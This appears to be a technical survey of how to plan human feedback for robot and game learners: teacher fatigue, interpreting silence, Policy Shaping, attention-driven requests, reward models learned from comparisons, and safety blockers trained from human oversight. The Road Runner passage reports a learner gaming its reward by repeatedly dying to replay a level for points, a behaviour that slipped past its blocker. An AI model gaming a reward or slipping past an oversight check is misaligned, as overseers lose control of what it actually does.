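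The formula assumes that the teacher is equally likely to be wrong about good and bad actions. A tired teacher may instead approve everything. If the learner acts correctly 80% of the time, that teacher is right 80% of the time, but the answers carry no information because they would be the same whatever the learner did. The planner should therefore measure the teacher's accuracy separately for good and bad actions.

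### Shorter sessions and better timing

Whether shorter sessions help depends on how fast accuracy falls and how long each session takes to set up. Suppose a teacher gives a judgement every 3 seconds for an hour, with an accuracy of 90% in the first 15 minutes, 85% in the second, 80% in the third and 70% in the last. The hour provides about 395 bits, but only 36 come from the last 15 minutes.

| Session length | Total bits | Bits per minute, no set-up | Bits per minute, 10-minute set-up | Bits per minute, 30-minute set-up |
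|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 159 | 10.6 | 6.4 | 3.5 |
| 30 minutes | 276 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| 45 minutes | 360 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| 60 minutes | 395 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 4.4 |

With no set-up time, the shortest session is best. The best length rises to 30 minutes with a 10-minute set-up, and to 45 minutes if the teacher needs 30 minutes to travel or prepare a robot. The calculation assumes that a break restores the teacher completely. Its accuracy figures are invented, but a planner can replace them with figures from a few trial sessions.

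Asking for most of the feedback early in the training run lets the teacher work while their interest is high and the learner's mistakes are obvious. The teacher can still tire if all this early feedback comes in one long sitting, so the planner can spread it over several short sessions and put the hardest questions near the start of each.

### Checking answers and adjusting for mistakes

Check questions have answers that the planner already knows. A few can reveal a collapse in attention, but many are needed to detect a gradual decline. With 20 checks and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so one session can't reliably distinguish 80% from 90%. A hundred checks would reduce the error to 4 points, but would take five minutes at 3 seconds each. Pooling 100 checks from the same part of several sessions gives the same precision without taking five minutes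 from any one session.

If nobody knows the right answers, the learner can repeat some earlier questions. A teacher who is right with probability p on each occasion, and whose mistakes are independent, will give the same yes-or-no answer twice with this probability:

chance of the same answer = p² + (1 − p)²

If errors are independent, a teacher with 90% accuracy on two-choice questions will give the same answer to a repeated question 82% of the time. This rate falls to 68% at 80% accuracy and 58% at 70%. People who remember their first answer will look more reliable than they are, so repeats should be spaced far apart. Repeats also can't detect a mistake that a teacher makes every time.

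Once the planner has an estimate of accuracy, the learner can give less weight to weaker answers. If several independent answers concern the same action, the best weight for each is:

weight = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

An answer's weight is 2.20 at 90% accuracy, 1.39 at 80% and 0.85 at 70%. One answer at 90% therefore outweighs two opposing answers at 70%, but not three. This weighting prevents the learner from being too confident in a tired teacher's answers, though it can't recover the information those answers have lost.

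Measured accuracy is a better basis for weighting a teacher's feedback than elapsed time. Lowering the weight based only on time is risky because some teachers get better with practice, and an answer late in the session may concern a rare mistake that the learner has only just begun to make.

### Choosing the least tired person

When several people can answer, the program can send each question to whoever is likely to do best at that moment. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) tested this for programs that choose which items people should label. A recommender ranked the available people by their past accuracy, mood and fatigue.

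The people were simulated, and fatigue reduced their performance by 2% in one set of tests and 4% in another. Across tasks such as recognising handwritten digits and predicting wine quality, the recommender led to fewer labelling errors than a method that ignored mood and fatigue. The trained models were also more accurate, but by a smaller margin.

If 2% means a fall in accuracy from 90% to 88%, each yes-or-no answer loses about 11% of its information. If accuracy falls to 86%, it loses about 22%. Avoiding these losses is worthwhile, but the simulation made performance depend on mood and fatigue, so a recommender that took both into account was likely to do better. With real teachers, the program would first have to estimate how tired each person was, and asking them repeatedly would add to their burden. A planner with only one teacher can apply the same idea by scheduling sessions at that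 person's best time of day.

### What keeps people willing to do the work

Rest and scheduling may not help much if people see no point in the task. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors had to comment on at least five conversations a week, alongside their usual teaching and marking. The researchers attended weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

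The tutors found the workload manageable but the work repetitive. They also couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. For the first two months the comments had no effect, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before using them. One tutor complained that the task was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". Faas and colleagues conclude that how tolerable tutors found the work depended more on its meaning than on its amount.

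In week 9 the researchers changed the interface and used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions. The tutors most valued a filter that let them choose which conversations to review and a page where they could share interesting ones with each other. Ratings of mastery, which covered how well tutors understood the task and their effect on it, rose for seven of the eight tutors. But in the final workshop the tutors were still unsure whether their comments mattered. The assistant had changed only once, and they wanted to see regular improvements.

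The tutors had only about three weeks with the new features, which all arrived together, and there was no comparison group. Their light weekly quota also makes the study more informative about boredom than exhaustion. Still, Isbell and colleagues had the same concern about visible results, and they designed Cobot to learn quickly from each user because they expected people to lose interest if their training had no clear effect.

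In robot teaching, the most direct application is to retrain the robot often and show the teacher what has changed, perhaps with a short video of it doing the same task before and after the last session. If retraining takes days, whoever plans the sessions can at least tell the teacher which corrections the next version will use.

Letting teachers choose what to review is harder to combine with efficient learning, because the cases that interest them may not be the ones where feedback would help the learner most. One compromise is for the learner to select 20 useful cases and let the teacher pick 10. The tutors suggested grouping similar conversations so that one comment could cover them all, which would reduce repetition and save time.

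Teachers also need to know what counts as good behaviour. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another, and several tutors asked for shared guidance. A planner who saw only the contradictory answers might blame fatigue and shorten the sessions, but the tutors needed someone to decide how the assistant should behave.

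## Planning for teachers who have other work

Even a rested and willing teacher may have other work, such as packing orders or writing reports. The learner then gets no feedback on much of what it does, and the planner has to determine how to treat the missing feedback. It also has to determine when the learner may call the teacher back, because every call interrupts the teacher's other work.

### What silence can mean

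Suppose the cup-sorting robot turns left with a red cup and the teacher presses nothing. There are at least four explanations.

| Meaning of the silence | When it is likely | What the learner can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The teacher responds only to mistakes | The action was probably right |
| Disapproval | The teacher praises good actions and ignores bad ones | The action was probably wrong |
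| Not looking | The teacher is in the room but busy | Nothing about the action |
| Absence | The teacher has left | Nothing about the action, and nobody can stop a dangerous one |

A learner can ignore the teacher's silence, as TAMER does. This avoids misreading it but loses information if the teacher is watching and has consistent habits.

### Inferring a teacher's habits

In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) asked people to train a cartoon dog to chase rats. Every two seconds a rat appeared at one of 12 points around the screen, and the dog ran towards one of the four edges. The trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing.

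The researchers classified each training session by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the correct actions and more than half of the wrong ones. The volunteers included many people with experience training dogs. The paid workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, and some trained a robot, a snake or an arrow instead of a dog.

| Trainer's habit | Usually responds to | Volunteer sessions | Paid sessions |
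|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Correct and wrong actions | 93 | 446 |
| Reward-focused | Correct actions only | 125 | 59 |
| Punishment-focused | Wrong actions only | 6 | 4 |
| Inactive | Neither | 3 | 10 |

Dog trainers commonly reward good behaviour and ignore bad behaviour, which may explain why so many volunteers did the same. But the paid workers also earned a bonus if the learner reached 90% accuracy, so the groups differed in more than experience. The learner's appearance made no significant difference.

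Loftin and colleagues describe each trainer with three probabilities. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent after an action that seems right with probability μ⁺, and stays silent after one that seems wrong with probability μ⁻. This gives:

chance of silence after a correct action = (1 − ε) × μ⁺ + ε × μ⁻

chance of silence after a wrong action = ε × μ⁺ + (1 − ε) × μ⁻

For a strongly reward-focused trainer, μ⁺ might be 0.1, μ⁻ 0.9 and ε 0.05. Silence then follows 14% of correct actions and 86% of wrong ones. If the learner starts with a 50% probability that an action is correct, one silence lowers it to 14%. The same silence would raise it to 86% with a punishment-focused trainer and leave it at 50% with a balanced one.

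Their first algorithm, SABL, makes this calculation after every action but must be given the trainer's habits in advance. The second, I-SABL, estimates them during training. Once explicit feedback has shown the right action in some situations, the learner can compare how often the trainer was silent after right and wrong actions there. It then uses those rates to interpret silence in other situations.

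In a study that 26 volunteers completed, I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a version of SABL that ignored silence. The two took about the same time to get half or three-quarters of the task right, probably because I-SABL needs some explicit feedback before it can infer anything. Most of these volunteers were reward-focused, so the study favoured a method that learns from silence.

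An earlier study with 71 volunteers compared SABL, which at that point ignored silence, with two methods that treated feedback as a numerical reward. SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, while the other two learned it in 17% and 19%. One of the numerical methods counted silence as a reward of 0, so an action that had earned praise looked worse each time the trainer did nothing.

Loftin and colleagues also used simulated trainers to measure the harm from a wrong assumption. On a 15-by-15 grid, the learner had to work out the trainer's goal and which obstacles to avoid.

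| How the learner treats silence | Steps with a reward-focused trainer | Steps with a punishment-focused trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes the correct habit | 65 | 51 |
| Infers the habit (I-SABL) | 69 | 76 |
| Ignores silence | 153 | 191 |
| Assumes the opposite habit | Usually failed | Usually failed |

With I-SABL, the punishment-focused trainer gave 15 pieces of feedback on average and the reward-focused one gave 54. A planner could therefore reduce key presses by asking the teacher to respond only to mistakes, which become rarer as the learner improves. The teacher would still have to watch every action, because silence signals approval only if the teacher saw the action.

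The model also assumes that teachers' habits don't change. In the earlier volunteer study, about 15% of sessions changed category between the first half and the second, most often from reward-focused to balanced. The meaning of silence changes much more abruptly when a teacher leaves the room. If the learner has classified the teacher as reward-focused, two silences during a coffee break would lower its confidence in a good action from 50% to under 3%. The learner therefore needs to check whether anyone is watching before it interprets silence.

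### How approval changes the policy

Policy Shaping is a method for combining a teacher's judgements with what the learner has found out from reward. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues introduced it in *Policy Shaping*. The learner counts the approvals and disapprovals of each action in each state, and subtracts to get the net approval Δ. The planner sets the trust C, which is the probability that a judgement is correct. The probability that the action is good, based only on the teacher, is:

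P(good) = C^Δ ÷ (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

| Net approvals (Δ) | P(good) when C = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| −2 | 0.01 |
| −1 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.99 |

The learner multiplies this number by the probability of choosing the action based on its Q-values, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

probability of taking action a = P_Q(a) × P(good) ÷ sum of the same product over all actions

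Suppose the robot's four actions have equal Q-values, so each has a probability of 25%. One approval raises an action's probability to 37.5%, while one disapproval lowers it to about 6% and a second to under 1%. Wrongly counting silence as disapproval can therefore almost eliminate a good action. The robot will then rarely try the action again, so the teacher will have few chances to correct the error.

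Policy Shaping avoids this by not counting silence. A planner who wants to count it can limit the damage with a lower trust setting. At C = 0.7, one mistaken disapproval lowers the action's probability to about 17% instead of 6%, but genuine feedback also has less effect.

In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues used a stricter version that assumes only one action is right in each state. Approval of one action then counts against the others, so a single approval in the robot example would raise the approved action's probability from 25% to 75%. With a simulated teacher who judged every action correctly, this version achieved 77% of the largest possible improvement over learning alone in Pac-Man, and 45% in Frogger, a road-crossing game. When the teacher responded to only half of the actions and was right 80% of the time, the figures fell to 13% in Pac-Man and 22% in Frogger. A busy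 teacher might therefore be much less useful than the results with an ideal teacher suggest.

### Reading silence in Pac-Man

Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, tested the method and how to interpret silence with 26 people. Each person judged Pac-Man's actions in the same recorded games and, on average, stayed silent after 30% of the actions.

For the first two videos used in the analysis, the researchers didn't tell participants what silence would mean. They then told half the participants that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that Pac-Man would take it to mean it could have done better. Everyone next judged mirror images of the same two videos, which looked new but contained equivalent actions. Finally, learners used the recorded judgements while practising for 1,000 games.

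| Source of feedback | Average score, first board | Average score, second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People told nothing about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence meant good | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence meant bad | 459 | 410 |

Telling people that silence meant approval made their feedback much less useful, while telling them it meant disapproval made little difference. The simulated teacher did worse than uninstructed people because it recognized only one way to win and gave negative feedback on other good strategies.

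Cederborg and colleagues then changed how the learner interpreted silence. It learned best when it treated silence as approval, even with feedback from people who had been told that silence meant disapproval.

This could mean that people naturally stay silent when things are going well, but it could also result from how the videos were made. The experimenters had played the recorded games themselves, and their actions were better than random ones. Even without anyone's judgement, a learner that treated every recorded action as good did better than one that treated them all as bad. A new learner's actions are mostly poor, so treating silence as approval could do harm early on. The participants were also judging videos in front of them, so we can infer little from their silence about the silence of a teacher who has walked away.

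Among Loftin and colleagues' volunteers, silence more often followed mistakes, so neither approval nor disapproval is a safe default interpretation of silence. Before training starts, a planner could show the teacher 20 good actions and 20 bad ones and count how many of each get no feedback. If the teacher gives no feedback on two of the good actions and 15 of the bad ones, silence probably means disapproval. If the numbers are similar, the learner should ignore silence.

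### Exploring while someone is watching

Even if the learner ignores silence, it can use the teacher's presence to decide which actions to try. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2018), in *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*, propose Attention-Modified Policy Shaping, or AMPS. It extends Policy Shaping with two rules:

- While a teacher is watching, the robot has a 50% chance of choosing an action that the teacher has not yet seen in that state. Otherwise, it chooses one that the teacher has approved.
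- While it is alone, the robot chooses only approved actions.

If no action meets the relevant condition, the robot uses ordinary Policy Shaping. A robot that puts away dishes could try a faster way to stack glasses while its owner is in the kitchen and go back to the approved way when the owner leaves.

The researchers simulated a robot that had to push a cup to a spot on the edge of a table without knocking it off. They compared AMPS with ordinary Policy Shaping over 100 attempts, using the area under the learning curve, which is roughly the total reward over the run.

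| Attempts watched | AMPS | Policy Shaping | Advantage of AMPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7,024 | 4,878 | 44% |
| 50% | 6,854 | 5,441 | 26% |
| 100% | 6,832 | 6,446 | 6% |

AMPS helped most when the teacher was usually away. Its own score fell slightly as the teacher watched more, probably because it keeps trying unseen actions whenever the teacher is watching. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues note that ordinary Policy Shaping might match AMPS under a constantly attentive teacher if it explored more.

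They also tested the two methods with people and a real robot arm, using data from ten participants. AMPS had a slightly higher average reward during the session (p = 0.79) and a larger advantage when training continued in simulation (p = 0.085), but neither difference was statistically significant.

AMPS doesn't make an unattended robot safe, because the robot still explores by itself in states where the teacher has approved nothing. Sarraf and Short (2024), in *Information Transfer of Actions in Unexplored States using Policy Shaping*, propose that the robot look for actions similar to ones a person has approved in other states. This could extend the teacher's approval to more situations, but similar actions can have different results. For example, a robot that has approval to release a cup over a bin could break something if it released the cup over a shelf of glasses.

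The method also depends on detecting attention correctly. If a teacher stands beside the robot but reads a message during one of its actions, AMPS may record the action as seen. The robot then stops prioritizing that action when someone is there to judge it.

### Asking a busy teacher for attention

With AMPS, the teacher has to decide when to check on the robot. Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues (2019), in *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping*, transfer that decision to the robot. Under their method, Active AMPS, it requests attention only if both of these conditions hold:

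- At least t actions have passed since the last request.
- No action in the current state has a net approval of 1 or more.

The paper's pseudocode reverses the second condition, so the robot would ask only where it already has an approved action. The condition above follows the paper's written description, which fits the method's purpose.

The researchers first tested Active AMPS with a simulated robot that sorted four cups into two boxes by colour. It could place a cup, remove one, or announce that it had finished. The robot practised for 100 attempts with each method, and the results are averages over 1,000 runs. In the methods that used a teacher, the teacher could attend to at most one in three of the robot's actions.

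| Method | Actions that received attention | Area under the learning curve |
|---|---|---|
| Active AMPS | 18.7 | 8,881 |
| AMPS with requests at fixed intervals | 184.7 | 8,000 |
| Policy Shaping with attention at fixed intervals | 203.1 | 6,987 |
| Q-learning without a teacher | 0 | 5,738 |

Active AMPS had an 11% larger area than AMPS with fixed intervals and needed about 90% less attention. Better-chosen questions may explain only part of this difference, because the fixed-interval robot also kept trying unseen actions during its requests after it had found good ones, which lowered its reward. A version that asked at fixed intervals but stopped exploring in states with an approved action would separate the two effects.

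The stopping rule is also vulnerable to a teacher's mistakes. One wrong approval ends the requests in that state, and if no other action there has been approved, the robot will repeat the bad one whenever it is alone, whatever its Q-values. A teacher who is right 90% of the time will approve a bad action 10% of the time when asked to judge it. If the robot needed two net approvals before it stopped asking or treated an action as safe, the chance of two judgements wrongly clearing a bad action would be 1%, assuming independent mistakes, but the teacher would have to answer more requests.

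Counting approvals in each state works only if states recur. A robot that learns from camera images may never see exactly the same image twice, so under Active AMPS it would find no approved action and ask every time the minimum gap allowed, which amounts to asking at fixed intervals. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replace the counts with a neural network that learns from noisy feedback which actions are good, in *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces*. In simulation, their method matched or outperformed the alternatives they tried.

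### Copying words beside a robot

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues then asked twelve people to teach a real robot the cup-sorting task while copying lists of words by hand at another table. Each person completed three rounds of about 15 minutes, one with each method, and the researchers varied the order. Participants chose when to watch in one round, and in the other two the robot called them over and told them when they could leave.

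The robot performed twelve actions per round, each lasting slightly over a minute. It judged attention by using an overhead camera to detect the red jacket each participant wore. It checked only before starting an action, so anyone who arrived halfway through had to wait for the next one.

| Who chose the times | Words copied | Actions with feedback | Words per action without feedback | Annoyance (1 to 4) |
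|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, using Active AMPS | 136 | 3.0 | 15.1 | 1.3 |
| Robot, at fixed intervals | 120 | 4.0 | 15.0 | 1.5 |
| Participant | 77 | 5.8 | 12.4 | 1.8 |

People copied 78% more words with Active AMPS than when they decided for themselves when to give feedback. Requests at fixed intervals alone provided about three-quarters of that gain, and they don't require an estimate of what the robot already knows. A planner could start with a timer and add that estimate only if the requests are still a burden.

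When the robot asked for feedback, participants copied almost the same number of words per action without feedback under both methods, so Active AMPS seems to have saved time simply by making one request fewer. When participants chose their own times, they gave more feedback and also copied fewer words during the actions on which they gave none. Deciding when to look, glancing at the robot or waiting for an action to finish could explain this extra loss, but the study didn't measure these separately.

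The differences in annoyance, and in how well or quickly participants thought the robot had learned, were not statistically significant. When the researchers continued the training in simulation, all three methods performed almost equally. Twelve actions are too few to show that the robot learned as well with less feedback, especially since it had already practised for 47 actions before each round.

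The short rounds may also understate how many requests Active AMPS can avoid. In the run used to prepare the robot, it first skipped a request at action 21 and had stopped requesting feedback by action 73, whereas the fixed-interval method would have continued. The difference between the two methods should grow over a longer period.

Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, cite this study and two others to argue that the placement of feedback matters more than its amount. The cup-sorting simulation fits that argument, but the experiment with people supports it only for the teacher's productivity, because the robot's learning didn't differ.

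Three participants suggested ways to make it easier to teach from the copying table, including giving feedback remotely. If a task doesn't require the teacher to be there, a short video on a phone could spare them the walk between jobs. They would also be able to judge an action after it had finished, but not to stop a dangerous one.

### When an interruption costs least

Active AMPS times its requests to be useful to the robot, regardless of what the teacher is doing. Someone copying separate words can stop after any of them, but a person interrupted halfway through a calculation may lose track of it, so the same number of requests could do more harm.

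Research on office work suggests that the timing of a request affects how much it disrupts a person's other work. *Effects of Instant Messaging Interruptions on Computing Tasks* (2000) reports that people took significantly longer to finish a task when a message arrived while they were evaluating their results than when it arrived in other phases. People also took longer to deal with messages unrelated to the task and were slower to resume their work afterward. A robot's question will usually be unrelated to the teacher's other job, so the teacher may also be slow to return to that job after answering.

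Bailey and Konstan (2006) proposed that the gap between two tasks is a good time to interrupt, because people have released the mental resources needed for one task and not yet committed them to the next. Their experiment was designed to compare interruptions between tasks with interruptions during tasks such as adding, counting and reading. In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey looked for better and worse moments within a task by predicting the person's mental load. They found that the timing of interruptions affected people's emotional state.

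*A Method, System, and Tools for Intelligent Interruption Management* (Adamczyk, Iqbal and Bailey, 2005) summarises earlier findings that interruptions typically harm speed, accuracy and mood, and that waiting for a better moment reduces the harm. *Examining the Effects of Interruptions at Different Breakpoints and Frequencies* (Powers, 2019) notes that studies have found both harms and benefits, and that timing helps explain why the results differ. None of this research involved people teaching a robot, who also have to work out what the robot is doing before they can answer.

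A robot that waits for a natural break in the teacher's work saves the teacher time but may sit idle. Suppose a teacher packs orders that take four minutes each. Returning to a half-packed order takes 25 seconds, while starting a new one after an interruption takes 5. If ten requests arrive at random moments and the robot holds each until the end of the current order, the teacher saves 200 seconds. The robot waits two minutes per request on average, or 1,200 seconds in total. Holding the requests is worthwhile if a minute of the teacher's time is worth more than six minutes of the robot's.

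The trade-off is much better if the robot can track the teacher's progress through each order. It could then hold only the requests that arrive in the last minute of an order and send the others immediately. On average, it would hold 2.5 of the ten requests. The teacher would save 50 seconds and the robot would wait 75, or 1.5 seconds for each second saved. A packing station that scans each item could supply the progress information. The robot may also be able to do other approved work while it waits, which would make a longer delay acceptable.

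The planner can base the minimum gap between requests on the length of the teacher's tasks. In the word-copying study, a gap of two actions gave people a little over two minutes between calls. A teacher whose other job needs ten minutes of concentration would need a gap of about nine or ten such actions. A warning shortly before each call would give the teacher time to finish a sentence or note where to resume. Requests to prevent damage or injury should bypass both the gap and the wait for a break.

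## Training a model to stand in for the teacher

Better timing reduces interruptions, but a learner that practises for a million steps still can't ask a person about each one. Instead, the planner can collect some of the teacher's answers, train a second program on them to predict how the teacher would answer, and let that program score every step. Researchers call the program a reward model when the learner treats the score as its reward.

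The teacher's time then depends on how many answers the model needs. Further practice adds only computing time or wear on the robot, unless the model starts to give inaccurate scores and needs more answers from the teacher.

### Comparing clips and fitting a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this idea to train learners on tasks with far more practice than a person could watch. Their system runs three processes at the same time:

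1. The learner practises, adjusting its policy to collect as much predicted reward as it can.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from this practice, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person chooses the better clip, calls them equal or says that they can't compare them, in which case the system discards the pair.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far, and the learner carries on with the updated model.

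The reward model scores each step of a clip and adds up the scores. The formula that Bıyık and colleagues use for choices between two options then turns the two clips' totals into a prediction. If the totals are 3 and 2, the model predicts a 73% chance that the person will prefer the first clip. If the person picks the second, training lowers the scores of steps like those in the first clip and raises the scores of steps like those in the second. The researchers also assume that 10% of answers are random, which limits the effect of a mistaken answer.

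In eight simulated robot tasks, a learner trained on 700 human comparisons did almost as well as one that could see the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons. The learner improved substantially in most of them and beat the conventional learner in one, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert.

Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison on average, and the experiments used between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. At 5 seconds each, 5,500 comparisons would take more than seven and a half hours, so they fit within 5 hours only if each took close to 3 seconds. People judged less than 1% of the learner's behaviour. For an Atari game, the researchers estimated that labour cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and computing about $25, so even in 2017 further cuts in human time would have saved little money.

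Some of these results make the method look slightly better than it is. Each of the eight robot tasks had only one run with human answers, and in two of them a researcher gave the answers. In the Atari games, human comparisons often worked only as well as a set of simulated comparisons 40% smaller. Training also took about a day, with questions throughout, so someone had to be available for much longer than five hours.

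The timing of the questions explains how human effort can grow more slowly than practice. Christiano and colleagues lowered the rate as training went on, so that twice as far into training the system asked half as often. With a constant k, this gives:

questions between steps t₁ and t₂ = k × ln(t₂ ÷ t₁)

Each doubling of the number of training steps then uses the same number of answers. If training uses 100 answers between 1 million and 2 million steps, it uses 600 between 1 million and 64 million. At a constant 100 per million steps, it would use 6,300. The researchers chose this schedule in advance, so a learner that discovers a new kind of behaviour late in training may need more answers than the schedule allows.

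Carefully choosing which pairs to show people made less difference than one might expect. The system trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and selected the pairs on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

### Getting more from each comparison

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, made two additions to this loop.

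The first is a period of exploration before the teacher answers anything. An untrained learner moves at random, so its early clips are hard to judge and cover few states. In PEBBLE the learner first practises with a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited:

exploration reward = log(distance to the k-th nearest visited state)

By the time the teacher arrives, there are more varied clips to compare.

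PEBBLE's second addition lets the learner reuse old practice. Christiano and colleagues' learner relied on recent practice, because older records had been scored by outdated versions of the model. PEBBLE keeps every record and recalculates its reward each time the model changes. If 50 new answers changed the model, a cup-sorting robot could rescore all its past movements and learn from them again without moving its arm.

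Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE with a simulated teacher. After 1,400 comparisons on three walking and running tasks, it performed as well as the same learning algorithm given the true reward. Their version of the 2017 method performed worse than its own learning algorithm given the true reward, even with up to 2,100 comparisons. On four-legged walking, recalculating the rewards greatly improved performance, and exploration improved it further. Exploration also helped the older method in two of the three tasks, so a planner can adopt it without the rest of PEBBLE.

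The tests with people are less informative. The researchers themselves taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, whereas Christiano and colleagues had used 900. Both teams knew their systems well, and neither rated its backflips on a common scale. The result with a two-legged walker is more useful. The walker had earned the maximum score from a hand-written reward while walking on one leg, and the researchers trained it to use both with 200 comparisons.

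### A model that blocks harmful actions

A reward model steers the learner away from bad actions only after the learner has tried some, which is too late if one of them would break the glasses under the robot's arm. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained a model to take over a different part of the teacher's job, stopping such actions before they happen.

At first, a person watches every step of a slowed-down game. When the learner is about to take an unacceptable action, the person replaces it with a safe one and the learner receives a penalty. A neural network called the blocker learns from these decisions to recognise harmful actions. The researchers set its threshold low, so that it blocks some harmless actions rather than miss a harmful one. The person then leaves, the game returns to full speed and the blocker stays on permanently.

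Two of the researchers oversaw the learner for about four and a half hours per game. In Pong, they treated the bottom of the screen as a forbidden zone, and in Space Invaders, the learner was not allowed to shoot its own barriers. No harmful action got through in either game, while learners without oversight performed more than 10,000 in each. In Road Runner, where the learner had to avoid dying on the first level, the blocker cut deaths 50-fold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

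The blocker has to stay on because learners forget. In Pong, a comparison learner received large penalties for entering the forbidden zone but was not blocked, and it never stopped entering completely. As training continued, it would forget to avoid the zone and have to enter it again to relearn.

### Checking the cost of rare events

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time with this formula:

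C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person needs for one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each harmful one, and N is the number of harmful examples the blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. Multiplying them gives 15,936 seconds, or 4.4 hours, which is close to the four hours the paper reports for this phase.

| Case | Seconds per observation | Observations per harmful one | Harmful examples | Human time |
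|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, new learner | 0.8 | 166 | 120 | 4.4 hours |
| Pong, learner that already avoids the zone | 0.8 | 100,000 | 120 | 2,667 hours |
| Invented rare event | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 278 hours |
| The same event, with practice near the hazard | 1 | 50 | 1,000 | 14 hours |

In the second row, the researchers themselves warn that a learner that has mostly learned to avoid the zone enters it so rarely that collecting 120 examples would take 111 days without a break, or about 333 eight-hour working days. The third row applies the formula to an event that occurs in one state out of 1,000. Even at one second per state, a person would need about seven weeks of full-time watching to collect 1,000 examples.

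The ratio ρ offers the most room for savings, as the last row shows. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) lowered it by sometimes starting the learner close to an obstacle and by hiding the penalty for hitting it, so that the learner kept making the mistake. Oversight took about three hours in two simulated tasks and five in a third. The paper puts the time per label at 0.1 seconds. Nobody could judge ten separate states a second for three hours, so the figure is plausible only if the person marked the dangerous moments and the software labeled everything else safe.

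*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) proposes a learner that models its surroundings and therefore needs less practice under supervision. Saunders and colleagues also suggest this, but note that a faster learner can take up more of the human's time, because it soon stops producing the examples of harmful actions needed to train the blocker.

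The formula also takes N as given, but N is the hardest of the three numbers to know in advance. In Road Runner, the first blocker seemed to work until about 16 million frames into training. The learner then found that it could run along the top of the screen to the corner and wait there for its pursuer to kill it, so that it could replay the first level for more points. The blocker had probably seen no similar deaths in training. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among its 20,000 training frames, and the retrained blocker reduced the death rate by a factor of 20. The correction added little to the more than four hours already spent watching, but the planner would have to notice the failure first.

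### Imitating a person's live ratings

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) trained a stand-in from ratings that people gave while watching the learner. A teacher moves a mouse up and down a scale to show how well the learner is doing, and the learner adds this rating to its ordinary reward at every step. Meanwhile, a neural network learns to predict the rating from the state and action. When the person leaves, the network's predictions replace the ratings.

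Fifty adults with no experience of the system taught three games for ten minutes each, and the learners then trained for another ten minutes with the stand-in. In bowling, the method was only slightly better than the same algorithm without a teacher. In two maze games, where the learner had to find a treasure or catch a moving opponent, its success rate was up to 30 percentage points higher.

It is unclear how much of that gain came from the stand-in. Zhang and colleagues tested its predictions on attempts it had not seen, but to measure its contribution they would have needed a group of learners that trained with the ordinary reward alone after the first ten minutes. People who scored well on tests of spatial and other skills trained better learners, although the paper gives the correlation as 7.522, which is impossible because correlations can't exceed 1.

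In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) looked again at the same people's ratings and found that nearly identical behaviour often received very different scores at different times. They suggest that teachers raise their standards as the learner improves, rewarding exploration at first and later expecting progress towards the goal. Lapses of attention could also cause some of this variation.

To fix this, they compare each rating only with others from about the same time. Ten consecutive ratings cover five seconds and yield 45 pairs, with no extra work for the teacher. The program counts a pair as a tie if the two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale. It then trains a reward model on these comparisons, much as Christiano and colleagues did.

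After the teachers left, learners trained for another 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in the maze games. With the 15 people who had scored highest on the skill tests, the new models beat the original stand-in on all three games. With all 50 people, they did slightly worse in the treasure game. Having the models of all 50 people vote on each pair worked best in every game, and in the maze games it also beat a reward that experts had written.

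The voting version needs more than eight hours of human teaching for each maze game, because each game's model draws on 50 ten-minute sessions. That is worthwhile for a company that will train hundreds of learners on the same task. Someone who wants to train one robot might do better to spend an hour or two with a single careful teacher.

### Keeping advice as rules

A stand-in for the teacher can be a set of rules instead of a neural network. Most learners apply a piece of advice only to the state in which the teacher gave it. In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Bignold and colleagues let the teacher specify when the advice applies. For example, the teacher can tell a car to turn right if there is an obstacle on the left. The learner can then follow the advice in every state that meets the condition.

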